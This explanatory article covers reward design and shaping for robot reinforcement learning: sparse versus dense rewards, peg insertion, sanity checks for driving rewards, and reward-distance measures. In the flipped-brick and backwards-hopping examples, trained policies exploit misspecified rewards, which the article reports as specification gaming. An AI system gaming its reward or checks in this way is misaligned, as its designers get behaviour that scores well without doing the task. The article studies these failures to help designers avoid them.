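# Reward shaping and reward design for robots: task fidelity, optimisability and computability

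## Reward functions and the three demands on them

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot tries something, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. A person writes the reward function, the rule that assigns these scores, but doesn't specify the movements. The robot learns to do whatever the function rewards, including things its author didn't intend. Writing this function is called reward design. Reward shaping is the part of reward design that adds extra rewards to guide the robot while it learns.

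A parking robot is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes a mobile robot that has to stop at a docking station. Its state, meaning everything about the present that helps to predict what happens next, consists of its distance from the station and its velocity. Its action is an acceleration command. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it observes, and these days that rule is usually a neural network. After each action comes a reward, which in this example is

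r = −(w₁p² + w₂v² + w₃a²)

where p is the remaining distance, v the velocity, a the acceleration command, and the three w's are positive weights. The reward is never positive, and it reaches zero only if the robot stands still at the station without accelerating. The weights set how much a centimetre of error matters compared with hard braking. The instruction "park here" doesn't supply them, so the designer has to pick.

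The algorithm cares about the sum of rewards over an attempt, which is called the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Small changes in γ matter a lot. A reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps about 37% of its value with γ = 0.99 but about 0.003% with γ = 0.9, which is negligible for most purposes. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) warn in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* that a low discount factor produces short-sighted policies and can even make a controller unstable.

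The attempts can happen on a real robot or in a simulator. Real robots wear out, cannot run faster than real time, and often need a person to reset the task after each failure (in one classic balancing task, somebody has to return the pole to the robot's hand). Simulators avoid these problems, but small errors in the simulated physics accumulate, and in 2013 Kober and colleagues could report only a limited number of cases in which they had moved a policy directly from simulation to hardware. Simulation has since become far more attractive, mostly because of speed. For *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained their policies in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can speed up learning up to a thousandfold.

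Whether a robot trains in simulation or on hardware also affects which rewards are easy to compute. A simulator has exact values for contact forces, velocities and the position of every object. Lee points out that a physical robot cannot measure many of these directly. A reward that takes one line of code in simulation may therefore need a camera system and a month of engineering on a real arm.

### The task metric and the training reward

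Robot builders judge the finished robot by a task metric, such as the share of attempts that succeed. One option is to use this metric as the reward.

Sutton and Barto's standard introduction to reinforcement learning advises that the reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote this advice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and observe that practitioners seldom follow it. The textbook itself departs from it by adding an exploration bonus to the reward of one of its example agents. The advice is hard to follow because a reward that matches the task metric exactly is often sparse, meaning that the robot receives it only at rare events, typically 1 on success and 0 otherwise. An algorithm improves a policy by comparing outcomes, so if every attempt returns zero, it has no differences to learn from. Kober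 and colleagues give the example of a table tennis robot that is rewarded for winning a match and may never win one before it wears out.

So designers use a dense reward, which changes at nearly every step and reflects partial progress. The docking reward above is dense because it changes with each centimetre closer.

The name for this kind of help, "shaping", comes from animal training. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s taught rats to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, since a rat left alone might take forever to push it. Roboticists adopted the word in the 1990s. Mataric used it in 1994 for designing a richer reward function, and in 1997 Dorigo and Colombetti shaped a real robot by turning an expert's instructions into rewards while it carried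 out its task. Potential-based shaping, a more restricted form that is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, followed in 1999.

An experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) suggests that a dense reward is more than a slightly corrupted version of the metric that designers accept for the sake of speed. The experiment simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature's fitness score was the number of time steps on which it was not hungry. Water contributed nothing to this score, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and after drinking it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

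The three researchers then tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many of them beat every reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, but when the penalty was too large, the creatures stayed well watered and scored badly.

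This is a toy world with a very simple learner and a lifetime of 75,000 steps, so the numbers won't carry over to a robot arm, but the logic does. The metric defines good performance and the reward is used to teach the learner, which may do better on the metric in limited time if its reward is different from the metric.

### The reward design problem

That idea has a formal version. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, state it with four ingredients: an environment E, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm A, and a fitness function F that scores a finished policy (in other words, the task metric). Training on a candidate R produces a policy, A(E, R). The reward design problem is to find

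R* = the candidate R for which F(A(E, R)) is highest.

The reward function R is evaluated only through the policy trained with it. Comparing two reward functions therefore requires training and testing a policy for each, which is slow and helps explain why most practitioners still work by trial and error.

The formula also includes the learning algorithm, so the best reward depends on the learner as well as the task. Booth and colleagues define an optimal reward relative to a set of "learning contexts", which are combinations of algorithm, settings and environment. Shaping exists because real learners fall far short of always finding the best policy for a given reward. For a learner that did, no reward would work better than the task metric, provided the metric could serve as a step-by-step reward, which Booth and colleagues note is not true of all metrics.

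The set of candidates also limits the choice of reward, because it excludes any reward that depends on something nobody can measure during training. Ma and colleagues, who have a language model write reward functions as code, let it use only the variables that the simulator exposes. Human designers are limited in the same way.

### Task fidelity, optimisability, computability

The three demands on a reward function follow almost directly from this. The names below are for convenience, because researchers constantly make these demands but have never agreed on what to call them.

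*Task fidelity* is how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches the designer's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) calls this reward alignment and measures it by comparing the preferences that a reward function implies with those of a person. Booth and colleagues instead ask whether a reward "encodes the task", meaning that its best policy matches the best policy under the sparse metric. A reward can pass this second test by ranking the right behaviour first, even if it ranks the rest wrongly. Those errors are harmless to a perfect learner but can be disastrous for a real one that stops halfway. A reward may also fail in situations the designer never pictured, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants.

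*Optimisability* is how readily a given learning algorithm finds a good policy from the reward. Papers discuss it in terms of sample efficiency, learning speed or the strength of the learning signal. It depends on both the reward and the algorithm, so a claim that a reward is "easy to learn from" is incomplete unless it specifies the algorithm.

*Computability* is whether anyone can measure the reward where the robot trains, and what resources that takes. It gets the least attention of the three demands, and usually comes up as a complaint. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, complain that a dense reward on a real robot requires building a perception system first. Liu and colleagues dismiss as computationally prohibitive the early methods that queried a language model for a reward at every time step.

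Fidelity and optimisability alone don't explain why a person shouldn't watch every attempt and award marks for progress. Yet discussions of reward design often mention only these two demands. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), for instance, accurately describes a range from rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned to rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from.

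### A peg and a hole

Putting a peg in a hole, which a Zebra Zero arm learned to do in 1994, is one of the oldest tasks in robot learning. It shows how the demands conflict.

The obvious reward for inserting a peg is 1 when the peg is in and 0 otherwise. It is about as faithful to the task as a reward can be, and it can also be very easy to measure. When Schoettler and colleagues trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector, they gave it a reward of 1 whenever the connection was live and transmitting, which they call the exact true reward for the task. But USB was the only one of their three connectors whose connection they could detect automatically.

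The weakness of a success-only reward is optimisability. In the same experiments, errors as small as a millimetre could lead to consistent failure, so an arm that starts out moving almost at random has little chance of ever receiving its first reward of 1. *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020) compared several rewards on peg insertion and USB insertion, and the success-only reward produced no successes within the allotted training. Other teams have made success-only rewards work, but with help from human demonstrations or a hand-written controller.

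The second option is to reward closeness to the goal. *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the formula 1 − tanh(d), where d combines the errors in position and orientation. The reward is 1 when the peg is exactly where it should be and shrinks smoothly towards 0 as the peg moves away. In a simulator this takes almost no computation, and every small movement changes the reward, so the algorithm gets useful feedback from the first attempt.

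The peg can get close to the bottom of the hole without being in the hole. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in simulation. With a simple distance reward, their robot quickly found a spot on the outside of the socket and never explored the opening.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the hole runs down through a block 3 cm tall that stands on a table, and the target is the bottom of the hole, level with the tabletop. A peg resting on the table against the side of the block might be only 2 cm from the target. To get in, it has to climb to the top edge of the block (3.6 cm away), move across to the opening (3 cm away) and then go down. Using 1 − tanh(d), ignoring orientation and measuring d in units of 10 cm, the rewards look like this:

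| Position of the peg | Distance to target | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| On the table, beside the block | 2 cm | 0.80 |
| At the top edge of the block | 3.6 cm | 0.65 |
| At the opening | 3 cm | 0.71 |
| Fully inserted | 0 cm | 1.00 |

The idle peg receives 80% of the full reward, and every path to the hole first lowers that reward. If the attempt continues after insertion, full insertion still gives the highest total. But if the attempt ends at insertion, as is common, the successful robot receives a single reward of 1, while the idle one receives 0.80 for every step that remains. The reward function then misspecifies the task, because idling can score higher than succeeding, whereas before it only made the task hard to learn.

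Designers can recover some of the lost fidelity by changing the reward. The reward for the 2025 assembly policy adds sparse bonuses for alignment and insertion. Vecerik and colleagues wrote a two-phase reward that first guides the plug to the opening and then down into the socket. With this reward, their standard algorithm could solve the simulated tasks. They also warn that the weights need very careful tuning and that the two phases need a delicate balance, so this approach takes the designer considerable work.

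The remaining option is a human grader, who can tell a peg on the table from a peg at the opening, can give partial credit for a near miss, and is hard to fool with an arm that only hovers nearby. The problem is the time grading takes. Vecerik's attempts lasted at most five seconds, or about 30 steps. In one example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allots a million training steps to each candidate reward, which would be some 33,000 attempts of that length. At ten seconds per attempt, grading one candidate would take more than 90 hours, and the example has eight candidates in its first round.

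Judging robots by eye is also imperfect. Two of that paper's authors watched recordings of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. On a set of tabletop tasks, such as pressing a button, their ratings tracked the benchmark's own scores well, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation fell to 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient and to 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The study had only two raters, and some of the disagreement on humanoid tasks comes from a flaw in the benchmark, whose walking reward gives high scores to a robot that hops along facing backwards. But video also doesn't show how much force a robot uses to scratch someone's arm or push a peg.

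## Task fidelity: whether the reward expresses the task

The loosest standard for whether a reward matches its task is Booth and colleagues' test, which requires the reward and the task to have the same best policy. A stricter standard requires the reward to rank all policies, including mediocre and bad ones, as the designer would. One can also test a reward by asking someone which of two attempts is better and checking whether that attempt has the higher return.

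Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use three outcomes to show how a reward can meet only the loosest standard. The outcomes are easier to picture as places where a robot might leave a mug (the numbers here are made up):

| Where the mug ends up | Designer's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 10 | 10 |
| Table | 6 | 0 |
| Floor | 0 | 6 |

The best policy in both columns is to use the shelf, so test runs look perfect. If someone later fills the shelf, the robot puts the mugs on the floor. Stopping training early can have the same result, because a robot that can't yet reach the shelf may already have learned that the floor gives more reward than the table.

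Gleave and colleagues use their example to argue against the usual way of checking a reward, which is to train a policy and watch it. The mug reward would pass this check. A good reward can also fail it if the learning algorithm is at fault.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when one can be turned into the other using only three operations. These are multiplying every reward by the same positive number, moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing that action's average reward, and adding potential-based shaping, which is an extra reward of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any score for states.

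Moving reward between results can make a reward look wrong without changing how it ranks policies. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a bin and hits it exactly half the time, whatever its policy. A reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss makes a throw worth 0.5 on average, and so does a reward of 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. Both rewards rank all policies identically, yet anyone comparing a recorded hit with a recorded miss would say that the second reward is backwards.

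Agreeing with people on every pair of attempts doesn't guarantee that a reward ranks policies correctly either. Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and a penalty for a crash. The order of these three outcomes is the same whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 8.9 with the small penalty, which is better than staying parked, and −91 with the large one, which is worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that even error-free comparisons reveal only the order of attempts, which isn't enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Agreement with people is the strictest of these standards only if people also choose between gambles, such as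 staying parked for certain or setting off with a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed by the kind of reward that nearly all reinforcement learning uses, so an unfaithful reward is not always the designer's fault. This kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of attempts. For each of these definitions, it proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

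One of their examples translates easily into a robot. The robot shuttles between a left and a right station, and at each one it presses either a red or a green button. The designer wants it to press different colours at the two stations and doesn't care which goes where. A policy fixes one button for each station, so there are four policies. Write L for a reward at the left station and R for one at the right. Starting from the left, one round trip earns:

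| Policy | Acceptable? | Return per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, green right | Yes | L(red) + γR(green) |
| Green left, red right | Yes | L(green) + γR(red) |
| Red at both | No | L(red) + γR(red) |
| Green at both | No | L(green) + γR(green) |

The two acceptable rows and the two unacceptable rows have the same sum, whatever rewards the designer picks, because both sums contain the same four terms. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. For example, if the designer gives a reward of 1 for red on the left, 1 for green on the right and 0 otherwise, the policy with red left and green right has a return of 1 + γ. The same-colour policies have returns of 1 and γ, while the other acceptable policy has a return of 0.

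The right button at one station depends on what the robot pressed at the other, but the reward cannot take that into account. If the state also records the last button pressed, the designer can reward every change of colour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the results of Abel and colleagues as limits on rewards that use the same states as the environment's own dynamics. It also points out that another of their counterexamples depends on a state that the robot never reaches, which is a less worrying failure.

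Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that, for any finite environment, either find a reward that expresses the task or report that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm lists every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then writes the requirement that the acceptable policy earn more as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and solves all the inequalities together by linear programming. This requires complete knowledge of the environment, which is rarely available for a robot's workplace.

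They also ran the algorithm on random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all settings, some tasks had no reward that expressed them, so these failures aren't confined to contrived cases. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also proved that a task can have a faithful reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both, which is a concern for anyone who trains in simulation.

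Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that most tasks in each of three broad classes have no Markov reward that expresses them. Multi-objective tasks balance several aims, risk-sensitive tasks depend on more than the average result, and modal tasks concern what the robot could do (for example, that it must always be able to return to its charger).

This is probably not the main obstacle for most tasks with pegs and bricks, because whether a peg is in its hole depends only on the current state, and the reward function can check it directly. Designers' rewards usually fail to express the task for more ordinary reasons.

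### Reward functions for self-driving cars

The most thorough catalogue of common ways a reward fails to express its task comes from research on autonomous driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, and asked many of the designers for missing details. They propose eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward before choosing a learning algorithm or, in some cases, after watching a trained policy.

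| Sanity check | What failing it means |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for ways of driving as well as for results, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse gets a higher return |
| Indifference points | The reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse, or the reverse |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies keep doing something undesirable because it pays |
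| Missing attributes | The reward omits something people care about, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same thing, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until one particular algorithm behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor or when an attempt ends |

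The top four rows are faults in the reward itself, while the bottom four are warnings that it needs another look.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly contained shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely and found that none separated the shaping from the reward for the task, or discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy.

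The way these rewards were designed doesn't inspire confidence either. For eight papers, the researchers described how they designed the reward, and all of them had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in most detail, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an attempt.

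The preference check compares a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the reward functions were specified well enough to calculate both returns, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher return. This can happen when the rewards for progress over half a route add up to more than the collision penalty.

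The other two failed the check on indifference points, which asks how likely a crash has to be before driving and staying at home are worth the same. Suppose a reward pays +100 for a successful trip, −500 for a crash and 0 for staying home. If q is the chance of a crash, driving is worth

100(1 − q) − 500q = 100 − 600q

on average, which reaches zero when q is one in six. The reward therefore favours driving with any smaller chance of a crash than that. A penalty five times the size of the prize looks strict on paper, and the reward even ranks success, staying home and crashing in the right order, so nobody comparing single trips would notice a problem.

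Knox and colleagues convert this chance into a distance. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, one crash in six trips means one crash every 55 km. Lowering the indifference point to one crash in a million trips would require a penalty of about 100 million.

None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would still have favoured driving with 2,000 times that driver's crash rate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.)

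A serious objection to realistic penalties is that a car just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a penalty of 100 million will quickly teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a lenient penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Both approaches keep the definition of the task accurate, but the second still requires designers to work out how fast to raise the penalty.

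### The flipped brick

Sometimes a designer knows exactly what to reward but cannot measure it directly. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Their reward included 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for a finished stack. They inferred a grasp from the brick's height, checking whether it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

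While the reward for a brick-grasping robot arm was being designed, one version calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm learned to earn this reward by flipping the brick over without holding it.

The story became a standard example of reward hacking, usually in a slightly different form. The well-known account in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (DeepMind, 2020) describes an arm rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader asked why the arm didn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, where its bottom face would be higher still. Krakovna answered in the comments that the arm received a fixed reward for getting the bottom face above 3 cm. Extra height didn't increase the reward, so flipping the brick on the table was the easy way to get it.

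The 3 cm rule seemed safe because the designers had pictured only behaviours in which the arm was holding the brick when it was raised. But the algorithm reinforces any behaviour that increases the return, so if the arm happens to find a way to increase the measured height without grasping the brick, it will do that more and more. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A better learning algorithm makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find one of these unintended behaviours.

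Correcting the reference point would fix the flipping but not two other failures that Popov and colleagues encountered. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it never stacked the brick, because the grasping rewards would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Both failures came from rewarding the grasp when the task was to build a stack.

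### Measuring agreement

A sanity check can show that a reward is wrong without showing how wrong it is. Subtracting one reward function from another is not a useful measure of the error, because the size of the difference does not indicate how much behaviour will change. Doubling every reward produces a large numerical difference but leaves behaviour the same, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but call for opposite behaviour.

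Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that avoids this. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′), for action a taken from state s to state s′, with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If somebody has added a potential to the reward, it raises the original term and lowers the averaged terms by the same amount, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

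distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are identical, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Designers can calculate it without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much a robot can lose when it follows the best policy for one reward and the designer judges it by the other, as long as the transitions sampled to calculate the distance cover those that the best policies make.

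The random draws pair up states that no robot could move between in one step, and a learned reward may produce nonsense for those pairs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces DARD, a distance that uses knowledge of how the environment behaves to stay closer to realistic transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's distance, SRRD, adds further averages so that it still works when the sample contains only a small share of the transitions.

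STARC, the family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, has the strongest theoretical guarantees. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, and a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such guarantee. In an experiment on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

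But STARC's best versions require an estimate of how much return a policy will collect from each state. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing this estimate can take as much computation as the training STARC was meant to avoid. The estimates can also be poor outside small environments. On a simulated reaching arm, STARC gave a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance is 0. The copy was still closer to the original than a reward with a second target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) or the original reward with its sign reversed (1.71).

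All of these distances need a reference reward known to be right. This works for benchmarks, where researchers write the true reward themselves and test whether a method can recover it. The distances are less useful for designing a reward, because a designer who already had the right one would have little need for the comparison.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses a person's choices as the reference instead. If there are no ties, the formula is

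coefficient = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. The paper works through a driving example with four options: a safe trip, a policy that is safe 90% of the time and otherwise crashes, staying parked, and a certain crash. With rewards of 10 for safety, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, the risky policy averages 4 and ranks above parking. A sensible person would probably rank it below. The other five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This is the same mistake that indifference points reveal, and the coefficient picks it up only because one of the options is a gamble.

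In a test of the coefficient, eleven practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for a small version of the hungry-and-thirsty creature's grid. They picked the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time when they could see it. But the "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so the study didn't test how well the coefficient works when human judgement is inconsistent.

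In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, asking 11 practitioners to tune all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The reference was a real person's choices between video clips. Policies trained on the rewards of participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other participants. The groups had six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Even with the coefficient, tuning was tedious, and participants changed the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which removes the hand-tuning but still requires the human choices.

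It is unclear how many choices a designer needs. In the grid world, scores based on 12 attempts closely tracked scores based on 1,200. In a realistic racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted which rewards would produce the preferred driving only when the set of choices was large enough. The full set contained 400 choices, but the paper's design procedure collected only ten per round for at most four rounds.

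### Outcomes and means

In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which Knox and colleagues quote, Russell and Norvig give the same advice as Sutton and Barto, which is to reward what the robot should achieve rather than how it achieves it. Sutton and Barto add that knowledge of how to do the task belongs in the learner's starting policy or its initial estimates of each state's value. The lane-keeping rewards and the grasping bonus both go against this advice and show the problems it is meant to prevent.

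Practitioners can reply that when they rewarded only outcomes, the robot learned nothing. When Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for a finished stack of bricks, it made no progress. With a bonus for grasping, it slowly learned to grasp. A further bonus for reaching the brick sped that up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only after they added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack. They also warned that shaping usually changes the solution and that a small mistake can ruin learning completely.

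The same experiments also partly support the textbooks. Popov and colleagues started each attempt at a random point along a successful run, so that the arm sometimes began with the brick nearly in place. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough for the arm to learn the task within a million steps. But the successful runs came from a controller that could already stack bricks, and a designer facing a new task may not have one.

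As a compromise, Knox and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions. One rewards only outcomes and defines the task. The other contains the shaping, which the designer may tune by trial and error as much as necessary because it is part of the teaching method. The designer should change the outcome reward only if watching the robot changes their mind about what the task is.

They also recommend reporting the return from each function separately. This takes almost no extra work when the program can measure the outcome, and it makes failures like the flipped brick easy to spot. An arm that spent every attempt flipping bricks would have a high return with shaping included but a task return of zero.

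## Optimisability: whether a robot can learn from the reward

Suppose a robot has to get through ten stages in a row: find a cable, pick it up, turn it the right way round and so on, until the cable is plugged in. The reward is 1 if the robot finishes and 0 otherwise. Before training, the robot moves more or less at random, and gets through each stage with probability 0.3. Its chance of completing all ten is

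0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

or about one attempt in 170,000. All the other attempts return exactly zero, whether the robot failed at the first stage or the tenth, so the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless failure. At five seconds per attempt, a real arm would need almost ten days, on average, to earn its first reward.

Suppose the robot gets a reward for each of the ten stages it completes. It passes the first stage in 30% of its attempts, so it has something to learn from straight away. If it needs 100 successes to master a stage, the first stage takes about 333 attempts. From then on it always reaches the second stage, which takes another 333, and all ten stages take about 3,300. Without the stage rewards, 100 successes at the whole task would take about 17 million attempts if the robot still passed each stage 30% of the time.

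This idealised comparison assumes that the stages are independent, that a robot never forgets a stage it has mastered, and that any way of completing one stage is a good start to the next. The brick-stacking arm that learned an unsuitable grip shows that the last assumption can fail. The comparison also overstates the disadvantage of the success-only reward, because the robot would start improving after its first few successes. Raising its chance at each stage from 0.3 to 0.4 would make full success about 18 times as common. The disadvantage therefore comes mostly at the very beginning, before the robot has succeeded at all.

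### Exploration, credit, local optima and scale

The ten-stage robot has an exploration problem, meaning it rarely stumbles on behaviour that earns a reward. Reward sparsity alone doesn't determine how hard exploration will be. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that earn more than the usual baseline, and argues that low density doesn't reliably indicate a difficult task. A peg that starts a millimetre above its hole may well drop in by chance, even if hardly any of its possible movements earn a reward.

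A dense reward helps with exploration by rewarding small improvements. In one simulated task in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), a humanoid lying on the ground has to stand up. The sparse reward is 1 when the humanoid's centre of mass is more than 0.5 units high, while the dense reward increases with the height itself, so even a slight push off the floor raises it.

Once a robot earns a reward, the algorithm still has to work out which actions deserve the credit. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) gives the example of a backgammon program that is rewarded only for winning. Many moves separate a good opening from the reward, and any of them might have decided the game.

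A construction in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates this credit assignment problem. At each of H steps, the learner picks one of two actions, and one of them is better by a small amount Δ. The learner sees only a single label for the whole attempt, which is either 0 or H and equals the total reward on average. Take 30 steps and a Δ of 0.1. If the learner could see the reward at each step, it would only have to try both actions once. With the label alone, it has to compare the average label after one action with the average after the other, and the labels scatter by about 15 around their mean. It needs about H²/Δ², or 90,000, attempts before the typical error in this comparison is as small as the difference it is looking for. (The label is deliberately noisy, and an exact total would make the problem easier.)

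In apparent contrast, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that recordings with only a total reward are nearly as useful as recordings with a reward at every step, as long as they cover the relevant states and actions well. The loss can still grow as a polynomial in the number of steps H, such as H². Theorists consider this mild because the alternative is exponential growth, but with 30 steps H² is already 900. An untrained robot also lacks recordings with good coverage. For learners that must collect their own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a fundamental gap between the two kinds of feedback.

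Dense rewards ease exploration and credit assignment, but they can create local optima, which are behaviours that any small change makes worse even though a much better behaviour exists. Resting the peg against the outside of its block is one example, because the robot has to receive less reward before the peg can reach the hole. Algorithms that improve a policy in small steps easily get stuck in these local optima.

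The size of the reward also matters. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't affect task fidelity, but it can disrupt learning if the algorithm's settings suit smaller numbers. Noise makes this worse. Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker whose movements were partly random, and found that large shaping rewards could make a good action look bad after one unlucky outcome. Learning oscillated until Laud divided the shaping reward by four.

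### The reward horizon

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) combines delay and noise in a single measure, the reward horizon. Informally, this is the number of decisions a robot makes before it gets accurate feedback. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy visits, the rewards of the next H steps are enough to pick the best first action, with a small chance of error and a limited amount of noise. The horizon is one if every reward shows which action was best, and it is as long as the task if all the information arrives at the end.

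The theory uses a deliberately simple algorithm. In each new state, it tries every possible H-step plan often enough to identify the best, permanently adopts that plan's first action for the state, and moves on. The learning time doesn't depend on the total number of states, because the algorithm only has to learn which action to take in the states that a good policy visits. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon H. A robot with 16 deterministic actions has 16 one-step plans and more than a million five-step plans. Shaping can therefore greatly reduce learning time if it shortens the horizon.

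Laud and DeJong tested the idea on the simulated walker, which takes about 30 actions per attempt and tries to cover as much ground as possible. They took a shaping reward that worked well and delayed it by delivering its average every five or every 15 actions. They used Q-learning, which estimates the return that follows each action in each state.

| When the shaping reward arrives | Attempts until the walker averages 11 m |
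|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

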